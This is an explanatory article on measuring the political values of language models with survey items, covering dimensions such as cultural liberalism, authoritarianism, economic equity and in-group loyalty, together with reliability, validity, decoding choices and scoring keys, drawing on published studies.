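# Measuring the political values of language models with short survey items

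## Political values as dimensions, and how a survey measures them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them political questions. To describe the politics of the replies, researchers use attitude questionnaires from political science. They give the model short statements, such as "I am proud of the history of my country", record whether it agrees or disagrees, and combine the answers into scores on dimensions such as economic equity or cultural liberalism. A dimension is a line along which political values differ, and a score is a position on that line.

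Researchers began giving such surveys to chatbots in the weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, gave ChatGPT 130 statements: 38 from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters to parties; 30 from its Dutch counterpart; and 62 from the Political Compass Test, a popular web questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Their reported total of 630 includes repeats of the German and compass statements under five checks. They told the chatbot to choose from the listed answers, a method known as forced choice. Its answers matched the positions of the German Greens best (72.4%) and those of the nationalists worst (38.2%). The compass placed it as left-libertarian, meaning economically left and opposed to state control of private life.

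A few months later, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran the Political Compass Test on 14 models, some of which cannot hold a conversation. The models landed in all four quarters of the compass. Feng and colleagues then trained two of them further on partisan news and Reddit posts and tested them again. Further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, which runs from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most other shifts were small, but they generally went in the direction of the added text, which is some evidence that the scores reflect more than noise.

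Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, observes that most studies of political bias in language models still rely on multiple-choice questions written for people, and objects that these questions don't resemble what users type. Academic groups use the scores to audit models for bias or to compare a model's answers with those of a country's population. Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's political lean affects practical tasks such as detecting hate speech. The television producer Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, a website that gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. He hopes users will consult it when choosing a chatbot and developers when adjusting one.

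### Why one left-right line is not enough

A retired dockworker might want higher taxes on the rich and tighter rules for employers, but also less immigration and a return to traditional morals. On a single left-right scale, the left-wing economic views and right-wing social views cancel out, which places the dockworker in the centre with people who have mild opinions about everything.

Hillen and Steiner (2019), in *Citizens with economically left-wing and culturally right-wing views vote less*, call such voters left-authoritarians and find many of them in Western Europe, but few parties that share their mix of views. When parties in 14 countries were placed on an economic and a cultural axis, eight countries had no party in the left-authoritarian quarter. Left-authoritarians vote less and trust politicians less than people in the middle of both axes. In Finland, much of the difference disappeared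 in 2011, when a party with their mix of views had its electoral breakthrough. An analyst with only a left-right score could not have identified this group.

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, tested whether political opinion runs along a single left-right line, using survey data from 99 nations and about 326,000 people. They paired three cultural attitudes (on sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce) with two economic ones (on social welfare and private ownership of business). If opinion ran along one line, right-wing answers would go together and the correlations would be positive. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly positive in 7 to 21% of nations and significantly negative in 34 to 58%. The average correlations were tiny, between −0.01 and −0.06, so cultural conservatism does not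 universally accompany left-wing economic views either. The results suggest more cautiously that one can seldom guess a person's cultural views from their economic ones. Even this weak relationship may partly reflect measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero, because several of the attitudes were measured with a single question.

Majorities in many countries easily place themselves on the left-right line and describe its ends in similar terms, as Bentall, Zavlis and colleagues (2025) recount in *The structure of mass political belief systems*. The line also works fairly well for parties and for politically engaged people in countries like the United States. But factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated answers, has rarely found a single left-right dimension. The number of dimensions is less settled. *Cooperative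 and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* identifies two, based on five decades of research. Bentall and colleagues studied 2,058 British adults' views on 18 policy issues and found three clusters of attitudes, related to authoritarianism, altruism and personal liberty. The number of dimensions in a questionnaire is therefore partly its designer's decision.

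According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), averaging also makes language models look moderate, because their strong positions on single issues offset one another. The chatbot Grok, for example, leaned conservative on security and liberal on social justice.

### From construct to score

A commitment to economic equity is a construct, something that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, name political ideology as a standard case. To make the inference with a survey, researchers define the construct and write items, each of which is a statement or question with its answer options. After the respondent answers, researchers use a key to convert the answers into numbers. The key specifies which dimension each item counts towards, in which direction and with what weight.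 The items that count towards the same dimension form a scale.

Here is the dockworker again, with four invented items and answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Item | Scale | Answer | Points after keying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state should narrow the gap between high and low incomes. | Economic equity | 5 | 5 |
| Business does best when government leaves it alone. | Economic equity, reversed | 2 | 4 |
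| Same-sex couples should be free to marry. | Cultural liberalism | 1 | 1 |
| Schools should teach respect for traditional customs. | Cultural liberalism, reversed | 4 | 2 |

Two of the items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6. With equal weights, the dockworker scores (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 on economic equity and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 on cultural liberalism. The average of the two scores is 3.0, the same as for someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to all four items.

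Every step in the chain involves a choice that can't be seen in the final number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, emphasize the definition. In ordinary speech, "economic equity" covers equal incomes, equal opportunities and fair wages, among other things, so researchers have to decide which of these they want to measure before writing items. Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose notion to the test. When that happens, two groups can publish different scores under the same name without noticing that they measured different things.

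### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach explain measurement error with a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*-th reading with a ruler is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error of that reading. When the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches *h*. Now take the heights from dating profiles instead. Men and women both overstate their height there, and men overstate it more. Averaging ten thousand profiles removes the scatter and leaves the exaggeration untouched.

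Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when the measurement is repeated or irrelevant details change. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the interpretation people give it. The average height stated in the dating profiles could be very stable and still be wrong, and a questionnaire could give a very stable "authoritarianism" score that mostly reflects a habit of agreeing.

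Hartmann and colleagues did a small reliability check by giving ChatGPT the same German statements a second time, in the same order. Agreement with the Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8%, while agreement with the nationalists rose from 38.2% to 44.7%. The Greens stayed first, so the broad conclusion held, but a five-point difference between two parties in that study is too small to rely on. For language models, *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) extends reliability to include consistency across paraphrased prompts, random seeds and time. Repeating a survey is easy, since a model can take it a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier runs. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a harder requirement, stability from one version of a model to the next. A score for "ChatGPT" without a version and a date may describe a system that its maker has since replaced.

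Validity takes several sorts of evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven, of which four matter most for political scores.

Content validity is how well the items match the definition of what they are meant to measure. If a researcher defines economic equity as covering incomes, working conditions and public services, a scale of five statements about income tax lacks content validity, however well the statements are written. People who know the subject have to judge content validity by reading the items, and no statistic can replace their judgment.

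A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with validated measures of the same or a similar construct. For example, a model that scores high on one economic equity scale should score high on another. But two forced-choice questionnaires can agree because of a fault in their shared format, rather than because they measure the same construct. Agreement between a questionnaire and a different kind of measure, such as human ratings of the model's essays, is therefore stronger evidence.

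Discriminant validity is the opposite check, that scores do not correlate too strongly with measures of other constructs. The threshold is a matter of judgement, since different constructs are often related. Economic and cultural attitudes go together among politically engaged Americans but not in much of the world, so a correlation that would be suspicious in one population is ordinary in another. There is no agreed benchmark for language models.

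Predictive validity also requires that the score predict something outside the questionnaire. This might be how people vote or, for a model, which side its summaries and advice favour.

This kind of evidence does not carry over automatically. Wallach and colleagues insist that researchers re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and they warn against naively applying tests designed for humans to AI systems. A scale that has worked on thousands of adults needs almost entirely new evidence of validity when researchers give it to a language model.

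### How a language model answers

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given position in a text, the model computes a raw number *zᵢ* for every token *i* in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)*

The user or operator sets the temperature *T*. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives "Agree" a probability of 0.50 and "Disagree" 0.45. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so 100 runs will return "Agree" about 50 times and "Disagree" about 45 times. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns "Agree" every time, and the output no longer shows that the two answers were nearly tied. A researcher with access to the probabilities can read them directly instead of sampling.

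Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tabulates how 25 survey-based studies obtained their answers. Five read the answer probabilities directly, and ten appear to have recorded a single answer per question. Libovický's own experiment suggests that recording a single answer is risky. With a Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning before each answer, the mean squared difference from the average American respondent was 0.022 under sampling and 0.188 under greedy decoding. The largest gap between any two of the countries compared was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. The model therefore looked fairly close to Americans under sampling, but under greedy decoding it looked further from them than Iranians are from Germans.

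What counts as an answer also depends on the kind of model. A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns by filling in hidden words and does not converse. Feng and colleagues gave these models a political statement followed by "I ... with this statement", with the verb hidden, and compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". A difference of more than 0.3 between the two totals counted as strong agreement or disagreement.

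A base model, such as GPT-2, continues whatever text it receives. Feng and colleagues had such models respond to each statement ten times and used a second program to classify the responses as agreeing or disagreeing. Some responses strayed from the statement. For example, when given the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote some lines about women entrepreneurs and hiring.

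Chat models begin as base models. As Hartmann and colleagues describe it for ChatGPT, people first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The developers then trained a second model on rankings of candidate answers by quality, and used it to reward the chat model for answers like the highly ranked ones. A chat model follows instructions, which makes forced choice practical, but its answers also reflect what the company and its raters preferred. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone how much of it comes from those preferences and how much from the text the base model was trained on.

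### Who is answering

Survey researchers assume that a respondent, the person who fills in a questionnaire, has fairly stable views and that the answers report them. Bentall and colleagues cite a long line of research finding that many citizens have no coherent set of political attitudes, so the assumption is questionable even for people. It is more questionable for a language model, because the model has learned from text by authors of every political persuasion and can write like any of them.

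*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take the Political Compass Test in assigned political roles. GPT-4's answers fitted the roles, including those at odds with its usual left-libertarian result, while GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing libertarian from authoritarian roles. Most published scores describe how a chat model answers by default, with no role assigned. Those answers may not match the model's description of itself. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT denies having any political orientation when asked directly, although questionnaires consistently place language models left of centre.

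Libovický mentions two other ways to think of a language model, as an ensemble of many agents and as a compressed library. In both, researchers treat one sampled conversation as comparable to one human respondent, so a hundred conversations are something like a sample of a hundred people, with a spread as well as an average. *Validity Without Ground Truth* casts the model as an adviser to a household instead of a respondent, so its survey answers are recommendations to somebody else. The word "respondent" is convenient, but a score belongs to a particular version of a model under a particular prompt, and a published figure that omits either is hard to interpret.

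## Defining the four dimensions

The Political Beliefs and Values Inventory (PI34) scores people on tribalism, cultural liberalism, anti-authoritarianism and economic equity. It comes from *Le Petit Machiavellian Prince* (Kopecky, Příplatová and colleagues, 2022), a study that compared the political values of people infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* with those of uninfected people. Among 2,315 online respondents, infected people scored higher on tribalism and lower on cultural liberalism and anti-authoritarianism. Participants reported their own infection status, and because they were surveyed only once, the study cannot show that the infection came before the attitudes.

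*Parasitic manipulation or side effects?* (Flegr, Hlaváčová and Toman, 2023) used the inventory again in a survey of 7,762 people. Before any adjustment for age and sex, infected people averaged 2.93 on tribalism and uninfected people 2.99, a small difference, this time in the opposite direction. The link with the parasite is therefore weak evidence that the tribalism scale measures tribalism.

Respondents rate each of the 34 statements, such as "I am proud of the history of my country," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The key is in an appendix to the toxoplasmosis study. Al Ali and Libovický (2024) used that key in *How Gender Interacts with Political Values* when they put the statements to Czech language models. A high score is conventionally right-wing only on tribalism, so anyone who averages all four dimensions has to reverse the tribalism score first.

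Kopecky and colleagues cite two older scales that divide political opinion into fewer dimensions. On the Pew Research Center's Ideological Consistency Scale, Americans choose between opposed statements in ten pairs, on subjects from welfare to homosexuality, and their choices add up to one score from consistently liberal to consistently conservative. On the psychologist Jim Everett's 12-item Social and Economic Conservatism Scale, people rate how positively they feel about such things as business, welfare benefits, traditional marriage and patriotism, and receive an economic and a social score. Positive feelings about patriotism and traditional marriage both raise the social score, whereas PI34 has separate dimensions for attachment to one's group and cultural attitudes.

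Wiezel and Shiota (2019) also arrived at four dimensions in *Introducing a New Four-Factor Measure of Political Attitudes*. They analysed answers about 29 policy issues and found separate factors for distributing resources, enforcing moral codes, responding to foreigners through immigration and trade, and protecting people against dangerous others. These match economic equity, cultural liberalism, in-group loyalty and authoritarianism only loosely. All four of their factors concern what the government should do, while the PI34 statement about history is about a feeling, and someone can be proud of their country's history and still want open borders.

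### Cultural liberalism

Cultural liberalism puts people's freedom to live as they choose above tradition and social norms. *Worldviews and Values as Bases for Political Orientations* uses this contrast in a question about how socially liberal or conservative people are. Most scales call the opposite pole social conservatism, which includes what Demel (2023), in *Beyond bidimensional measures*, describes as preserving ancient moral traditions. The dimension covers sexual morality, marriage, the roles of men and women, and religion's place in public life. A typical statement would be that same-sex couples should have the right to marry and adopt. The dimension excludes taxes and public spending. A strict definition also excludes immigration and the punishment of criminals, because a person can hold either view on them without caring about tradition.

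Few existing scales are that strict. *Economic Attitudes, Social Attitudes and Their Psychological Underpinnings*, a study of the Finnish political elite, measures social attitudes with four statements. They concern the rights of gay and lesbian couples, whether one's home municipality should accept a refugee centre, whether schools need stricter discipline, and whether traditional values such as "family values, religion, and patriotism" are a sound basis for politics. Under the PI34 scheme, the first statement would belong to cultural liberalism, the second to in-group loyalty, the third to authoritarianism, and the fourth to two dimensions at once. If a language model agrees with the fourth statement, nobody can tell whether religion or patriotism prompted it.

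A four-item scale like this one can still help sort politicians into liberals and conservatives, since the attitudes often go together among them. It is much less useful for describing a respondent whose attitudes might combine in unusual ways. A model whose answers support same-sex marriage and refugees but also favor strict schools would get a fairly liberal score, and the average would not show its answer on discipline.

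The boundary with equality is also hard to draw. Someone might support same-sex marriage because the state should leave people alone, or because the law should treat everyone equally. *Neural Correlates of Liberalism and Conservatism in a Post-communist Country* counts a single choice between statements for and against same-sex marriage towards liberalism, openness and equality, and subtracts it from traditionalism. This makes sense if the researcher believes that the answer expresses all four. But it also guarantees some correlation between the four scores, even among respondents whose underlying attitudes are unrelated. To test whether cultural liberalism and economic equity go together in a model's answers, a researcher has to keep such shared items out of both scales.

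### Authoritarianism

The usual definition comes from the psychologist Bob Altemeyer, who published the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale in 1981. It has three parts, which Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, set out as follows:

- **Authoritarian aggression** is support for harming people when a proper authority has sanctioned it.
- **Authoritarian submission** is acceptance of authority and compliance with it.
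- **Conventionalism** is a strong commitment to traditional social norms.

Altemeyer's scale replaced the F-scale, which Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in 1950 in *The Authoritarian Personality*. The F-scale has 30 statements in nine categories, including the three above. One of its statements on aggression is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Later researchers criticised the scale's quality, but it is still used, including on language models.

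Authoritarianism in this sense is different from wanting a large state. Someone can support high taxes and free hospitals but detest obedience, while someone else can want a tiny state that punishes harshly. PI34 scores this dimension as anti-authoritarianism, so an authoritarian respondent gets a low score.

The definitions of authoritarianism and cultural liberalism overlap on conventionalism. *Artificial Authority* (Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, 2026) describes a ten-item version of Altemeyer's scale that includes the reverse-keyed statement "Gays and lesbians are just as healthy and moral as anybody else." The statement doesn't mention authority, yet disagreeing with it raises a respondent's authoritarianism score. A member of a small religious community who considers homosexuality sinful would therefore look more authoritarian, even if they distrusted every government, court and police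 force. If a cultural liberalism scale used the same statement, the same answer would also make this person look less culturally liberal, and any correlation between the two scores would partly reflect the shared statement.

*Beyond Left and Right* found that attitudes to authority and culture formed separate dimensions in India. The researchers gave 541 people 48 statements written for Indian politics and extracted three factors from their answers: cultural norms based on purity, obedience to hierarchy, and economic ideology. The study covers only one country, and factor analysis only finds structure among the statements that someone has chosen to include. Still, the result supports PI34's decision to score cultural liberalism and anti-authoritarianism separately. It also makes a total score on Altemeyer's scale a poor check on PI34's anti-authoritarianism score. The scale's aggression and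 submission statements alone would make a better comparison.

The word "traditional" causes another problem. If adherence to traditional norms is part of the definition, a revolutionary who wants to silence and punish conservatives cannot score high, even if that person longs for a strong leader. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether left-wing authoritarianism exists, and the idea became known in the field as the Loch Ness Monster. Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, built a scale for it using six samples with 7,258 people and compared it with more than 50 related variables. The scale covers aggression against people at the top of the existing hierarchy, rejection of conventional values, and support for censorship from above. They found that left-wing and right-wing authoritarians share a set of personality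 traits, ways of thinking, beliefs and values, which they suggest might be the "heart" of authoritarianism.

Authoritarianism can be left-wing, as it was among people under communist rule who submitted to the government and wanted dissidents punished. One can object that people who attack established authorities are rebels rather than authoritarians, but this objection works better for countries where the authorities are conservative. A low score on a right-wing authoritarianism scale is therefore ambiguous, because the respondent may dislike coercion or may want to coerce different people. Since researchers often find chat models left of centre, such a scale is likely to miss any authoritarian tendencies they have. Testing for those tendencies requires statements about silencing or punishing people whom the left dislikes.

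### Economic equity

Ellwood (2022), in *A common parasitic disease called toxoplasmosis might alter a person's political beliefs*, summarizes PI34's economic equity dimension as a fair and equal society. This is too broad a basis for survey statements, because nearly everyone favours fairness. Flegr and colleagues use a narrower term for the same dimension, "economic egalitarianism". A workable definition is the view that income, wealth and the advantages they bring should be spread more evenly than a free market would spread them. An example of a survey statement for this dimension is "The state should narrow the gap between high and low incomes."

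Equality between social groups is different from equality of income. Someone who believes in equal chances for every ethnic group may be content for some people to earn a hundred times as much as others. Psychologists measure attitudes to group equality with the Social Dominance Orientation scale, whose most widely used version has 16 statements. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik quote two that express opposite views: "Some groups of people must be kept in their place" and "We should work to give all groups an equal chance to succeed."

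Scales of economic attitudes often mix equality of outcome with support for the welfare state. *Economic Attitudes, Social Attitudes and Their Psychological Underpinnings* uses four economic statements. One is about whether large income differences are an acceptable reward for talent and dedication. The other three are about privatizing public services, raising taxes rather than cutting services and benefits, and the burden that services and benefits put on the public budget. A voter who wants excellent free hospitals but accepts surgeons earning ten times as much as nurses would look mostly left-wing on this scale, because three of the four statements are about services. A scale only about income gaps would place the same voter on the right.

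Demel describes economic conservatism in terms of how far governments should regulate businesses and citizens' lives. Regulation need not involve redistribution, since a government can break up monopolies and inspect factories without giving money to the poor.

These attitudes are related but not interchangeable. Turska-Kawa and Pilch (2022), in *Political beliefs and the acceptance of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic restrictions*, used a Polish questionnaire that measures acceptance of capitalism and opposition to welfare separately. Someone may support private ownership of business and still want generous benefits. An "economic equity" score composed mainly of welfare statements is therefore at best a rough measure of someone's views on markets. A published score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish the statements.

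### In-group loyalty

PI34 calls this dimension tribalism. Ellwood explains it as loyalty to one's tribe together with an "us versus them" mentality. A person can have either part without the other. Someone may love their country and welcome foreigners, or resent foreigners without feeling any particular attachment to the country.

The loyalty items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are mostly about attachment. The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues designed the questionnaire to measure several kinds of moral concern, including loyalty to one's group. Respondents say whether they are proud of their country's history, whether people should be loyal to family members who have done something wrong, and whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. None of these items mentions outsiders. The last two are also not obviously political, so a high score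 may reflect devotion to family or colleagues as well as nationalism.

GESIS's *Cultural Pride and Political Pride (ISSP)* documents two scales of national pride, one political and one cultural, from an international survey programme. The political pride scale covers how democracy works, the country's political influence, its social security system and its fair treatment of groups in society. The cultural pride scale covers science and technology, sport, arts and literature, the armed forces, and history. PI34's statement about history resembles an item on the cultural pride scale. A Dane who is proud of Denmark mainly for its welfare state might answer it indifferently, and would then appear less attached to the country than they are.

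Uncritical patriotism is also a distinct dimension. *Worldviews and Values as Bases for Political Orientations* uses a scale of nine political values that separates "blind patriotism" from acceptance of immigrants. One statement used to measure blind patriotism is "It is unpatriotic to criticize this country." The scale also separates traditional morality from law and order, so it makes most of the distinctions that the Finnish social scale does not.

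Hostility to outsiders is also close to cultural conservatism. The Polish questionnaire that Turska-Kawa and Pilch used groups xenophobia with religious fundamentalism under cultural beliefs. But a devout person who welcomes refugees and a secular person who resents them could get the same combined cultural score. A researcher measuring in-group loyalty has to decide whether the score includes hostility. If it does, the scale needs statements about outsiders as well as pride, and it is worth scoring the two sets separately before combining them.

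### When economic and cultural views pull apart

Polish surveys are a good test of whether the economic and cultural dimensions can be combined into one score. According to Turska-Kawa and Pilch, culturally right-wing people in Western Europe and the United States are usually economically right-wing too. In Eastern Europe the correlation is more often weakly negative or insignificant, and studies of Poles quite consistently find a negative one. One explanation is that Poland was under communism for decades, so a cautious person who wanted to preserve what was familiar might want the state to look after the economy and its citizens. Religious tradition and economic protection could then appeal to the same people.

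*The role of fear, closeness, and norms in shaping help*, a study of help for refugees from Ukraine, reports results from a Polish sample who answered nine cultural and ten economic statements on five-point scales. Higher scores meant more right-wing views. The correlation between the two scores was −0.231, so participants who were more right-wing on cultural issues tended to be slightly more left-wing on economic ones. This relationship is weak, with the scores sharing about 5% of their variation (the correlation squared), but it is enough to make a single left-right score misleading.

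To see how, suppose an analyst averages each person's cultural score *C* and economic score *E*. If *s* stands for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, and *r* for the correlation between *C* and *E*, then the correlation of the average with the economic score is

*(s_E + r·s_C) / √(s_C² + s_E² + 2r·s_C·s_E)*

In the Polish sample, *s_C* was 1.01, *s_E* was 0.62 and *r* was −0.231. The formula gives a correlation of 0.37 between the average and the economic score, and 0.82 between the average and the cultural score. The "left-right" score would thus be mainly a cultural score, partly because people differed more on culture and partly because the two scores were negatively correlated. If the correlation had been +0.4 with the same spreads, the average would have correlated at 0.74 with the economic score and 0.91 with the cultural one, making it an acceptable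 summary of both.

Standardizing the two scores to have the same spread stops the cultural score from dominating the average, but the average is still a poor measure. It would correlate at 0.62 with each score, and someone with the dockworker's mix of views would still score in the middle.

Turska-Kawa and Pilch found differences that the average would have hidden. They surveyed 305 Poles online in May 2020 about pandemic restrictions. Religious fundamentalism, a right-wing cultural view, predicted greater acceptance of limits on labour rights and of limits on civil rights that did not directly affect safety. Opposition to welfare, a right-wing economic view, predicted less acceptance of social distancing and of limits on civil rights that increased safety. When they grouped participants by their answers, they found three profiles, which they called "Conservative Statists", "Liberal Laissez-fairists"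 and "Conservative Laissez-fairists". No group was left-wing on both dimensions.

The researchers recruited a small sample through websites and Facebook, so the missing group may well exist in Poland at large. But the result still matters when comparing a language model with Polish opinion. A model that gives culturally liberal and economically egalitarian answers would match none of the three profiles, yet a left-right score would place it on the left, next to people who gave similar answers to about half of the questions.

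### Authoritarian people and authoritarian governments

Authoritarianism scales measure a temperament, or how readily a person obeys, punishes and conforms, whereas support for authoritarian government is an opinion about institutions, such as whether a leader should have to face elections. A strict father who never questions his boss may still insist on free elections, and a tolerant economist may think the country would do better if experts ran it.

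The World Values Survey asks about institutions directly, by having people rate several ways of governing a country from very bad to very good, including democracy, army rule, rule by experts, and a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik gave six language models five such questions, along with ten statements from Altemeyer's scale, the 16 statements on social dominance, and nine Pew questions about the importance of principles such as free speech and honest elections. They questioned each model in the main language of the country it came from. They recoded the answers so that higher scores meant more democratic answers, then combined the scales into an index from 0 to 100.

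| Model | Altemeyer's scale, recoded (10–90) | Ways of governing (5–20) | Democratic principles (9–90) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM (Poland) | 80 | 10 | 90 | 100.0 |
| Le Chat (France) | 78 | 12 | 90 | 95.7 |
| ChatGPT (United States) | 74 | 14 | 90 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 64 | 12 | 89 | 33.0 |
| GigaChat (Russia) | 64 | 9.5 | 90 | 19.8 |
| JAIS (United Arab Emirates) | 52 | 14 | 89 | 0.0 |

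JAIS came last on the index even though it tied with ChatGPT for the most democratic answers about ways of governing, and PLLuM came first even though its answers were the second-least democratic. The ranking follows the scores on Altemeyer's scale, so the index is closer to a measure of temperament than of support for democracy. Across the six models, the scores for temperament and for ways of governing correlate at about −0.33. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but the result doesn't support treating the two constructs as one. The Pew questions provide no evidence either way, since every model scored 89 or 90 out of 90.

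Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik conclude that the models largely reflect the political cultures of their home countries. The models from Poland, France and the United States do score highest on the index. However, each model answered in a different language, so the differences might come from the languages or translations instead of the models.

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, argue that the organization of power should be its own dimension. They point out that arguments between left and right usually take democracy for granted, whereas the choice between democracy and authoritarianism concerns elections, civil liberties and checks on rulers. They tested eight models in English and Mandarin in three ways, starting with the F-scale. Each model rated the 30 statements three times, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English,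 Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, while Grok 3 Beta and Llama 4 Maverick were typically between 2.7 and 2.9. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, though the difference was statistically significant for only four. Llama scored 3.86 in Mandarin, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5 and close to the average of 3.84 for people in the 1950s.

The F-scale is an odd choice for this purpose, because a statement about punishing insults has little to do with elections. The second test measured the construct more directly. The models answered 39 questions about each of 197 current national leaders, such as whether they approved of the leader's handling of the economy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from −1 to 1. In English, every model rated democratic leaders above authoritarian ones. The gap was almost the same for Gemini (0.14) and Llama (0.15),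 although Gemini had rejected the F-scale statements much more firmly than Llama.

For the third test, the researchers asked the models for role models from 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the people named were political figures, and a second model classified 36% of these figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. The lists included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. This is limited evidence of sympathy for authoritarian rule. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political role models were authoritarian, but a country that has had few democratic leaders offers few to choose from. The models may also have interpreted "role model" as a famous person. When the researchers added a definition that stressed good conduct, the models named fewer authoritarian figures, but still some.

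Einwiller and colleagues also measure temperament, but much more thoroughly. They gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires that other researchers had validated on people. In the closed version, the model picked a point on the agreement scale. In the open version, it wrote out its reasoning, and three other models judged whether the text agreed with the statement. The researchers also wrote 120 short scenarios in which the model chose among five courses of action, and took 1,000 realistic requests, such as one for a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics, from an existing collection. They mainly report the percentage of responses that were authoritarian.

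For the open answers, this percentage ran from 15.1% for YandexGPT 5 Lite to 79.0% for GigaChat. For the realistic requests it was between about 1% and 7.7%. The figures for the open answers need care, because the three judges counted an answer as authoritarian only if they all agreed, and so they caught just 38% of the authoritarian answers. They also wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for both errors with the formula

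*p = (p̂ − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)*

where *p̂* is the share that the judges flagged and *p* the estimated true share. If the judges flag 31% of a model's answers, the estimate is 80%. Dividing by 0.35 also nearly triples any error in *p̂*, which helps to explain why the 95% confidence interval for GigaChat runs from 51.6% to 100%.

The closed answers have a different weakness. Einwiller and colleagues argue that the right reference point is zero, because a non-authoritarian respondent would reject every authoritarian statement. But a model that answered at random would score 44.7%, so a closed score of 30% could come from real agreement with some of the statements or from careless answers to many of them.

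They also checked whether the other approaches predicted which models would write authoritarian responses to realistic requests. The correlation was 0.01 for the closed answers (interval −0.47 to 0.61) and 0.65 for the open answers (interval 0.02 to 0.91). The intervals are wide because the comparison included only 14 models. A moderate relationship between the closed answers and the responses to realistic requests is therefore possible, but the study gives no reason to assume one.

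Five of the 15 questionnaires separate aggression, submission and conventionalism, and the models' results differed among the three. Conventionalism was common. Aggression was very low in the open answers but high in the scenarios, perhaps because developers train models to avoid aggressive statements but rarely train them on such scenarios. Submission appeared more often than the other two in the realistic requests. The three parts are worth reporting separately when the questionnaire allows it, because a model whose answers favor tradition and one whose answers favor having protesters beaten could get the same total on an authoritarianism scale.

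## Assigning statements to a dimension and a direction

After defining the dimensions, a researcher builds a key that gives each statement a dimension, a direction and a weight. Experts can choose these by reading the statements, or the researcher can estimate them from many people's answers. Anyone who uses an existing questionnaire relies on its key, which the maker may never have published.

### Judgement by experts

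Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, collected 1,378 questions from surveys around the world and sorted them by five dimensions, including social liberalism, economic left–right and commitment to democracy. A question could count towards one or two dimensions. They assigned 399 questions (29%) to none of the five.

Expert judgement needs no data, and it keeps the scoring key close to the definition of each dimension. A researcher who has defined cultural liberalism to exclude immigration can leave immigration statements out of that scale. Ibrahim and colleagues instead grouped attitudes to immigrants, abortion and homosexuality under social liberalism, a choice that readers can see and dispute.

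The obvious weakness is that experts disagree. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had two members of their team label 89 statements, first as left or right and then as economic or cultural. They reported the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of statements on which the coders agreed and *pₑ* the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for the left or right labels and 0.76 for the economic or cultural labels. If both coders used each label about half the time, *pₑ* is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.77 means they agreed on about 88% of the statements and disagreed on roughly ten. This agreement is decent, but ten disputed statements are enough to affect scores on a short scale.

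Two coders can also agree on a wrong assignment. Ibrahim and colleagues' dimension of democratic commitment combines authoritarian values with satisfaction with how democracy is working. Someone who wants free elections but believes the government has rigged them will be dissatisfied, and so could look less committed to democracy. This dimension had the lowest reliability of the five, 0.60, compared with 0.83 for distrust of elites. Combining values and satisfaction in one scale might explain the low reliability, although reliability also depends on how many questions each person answered.

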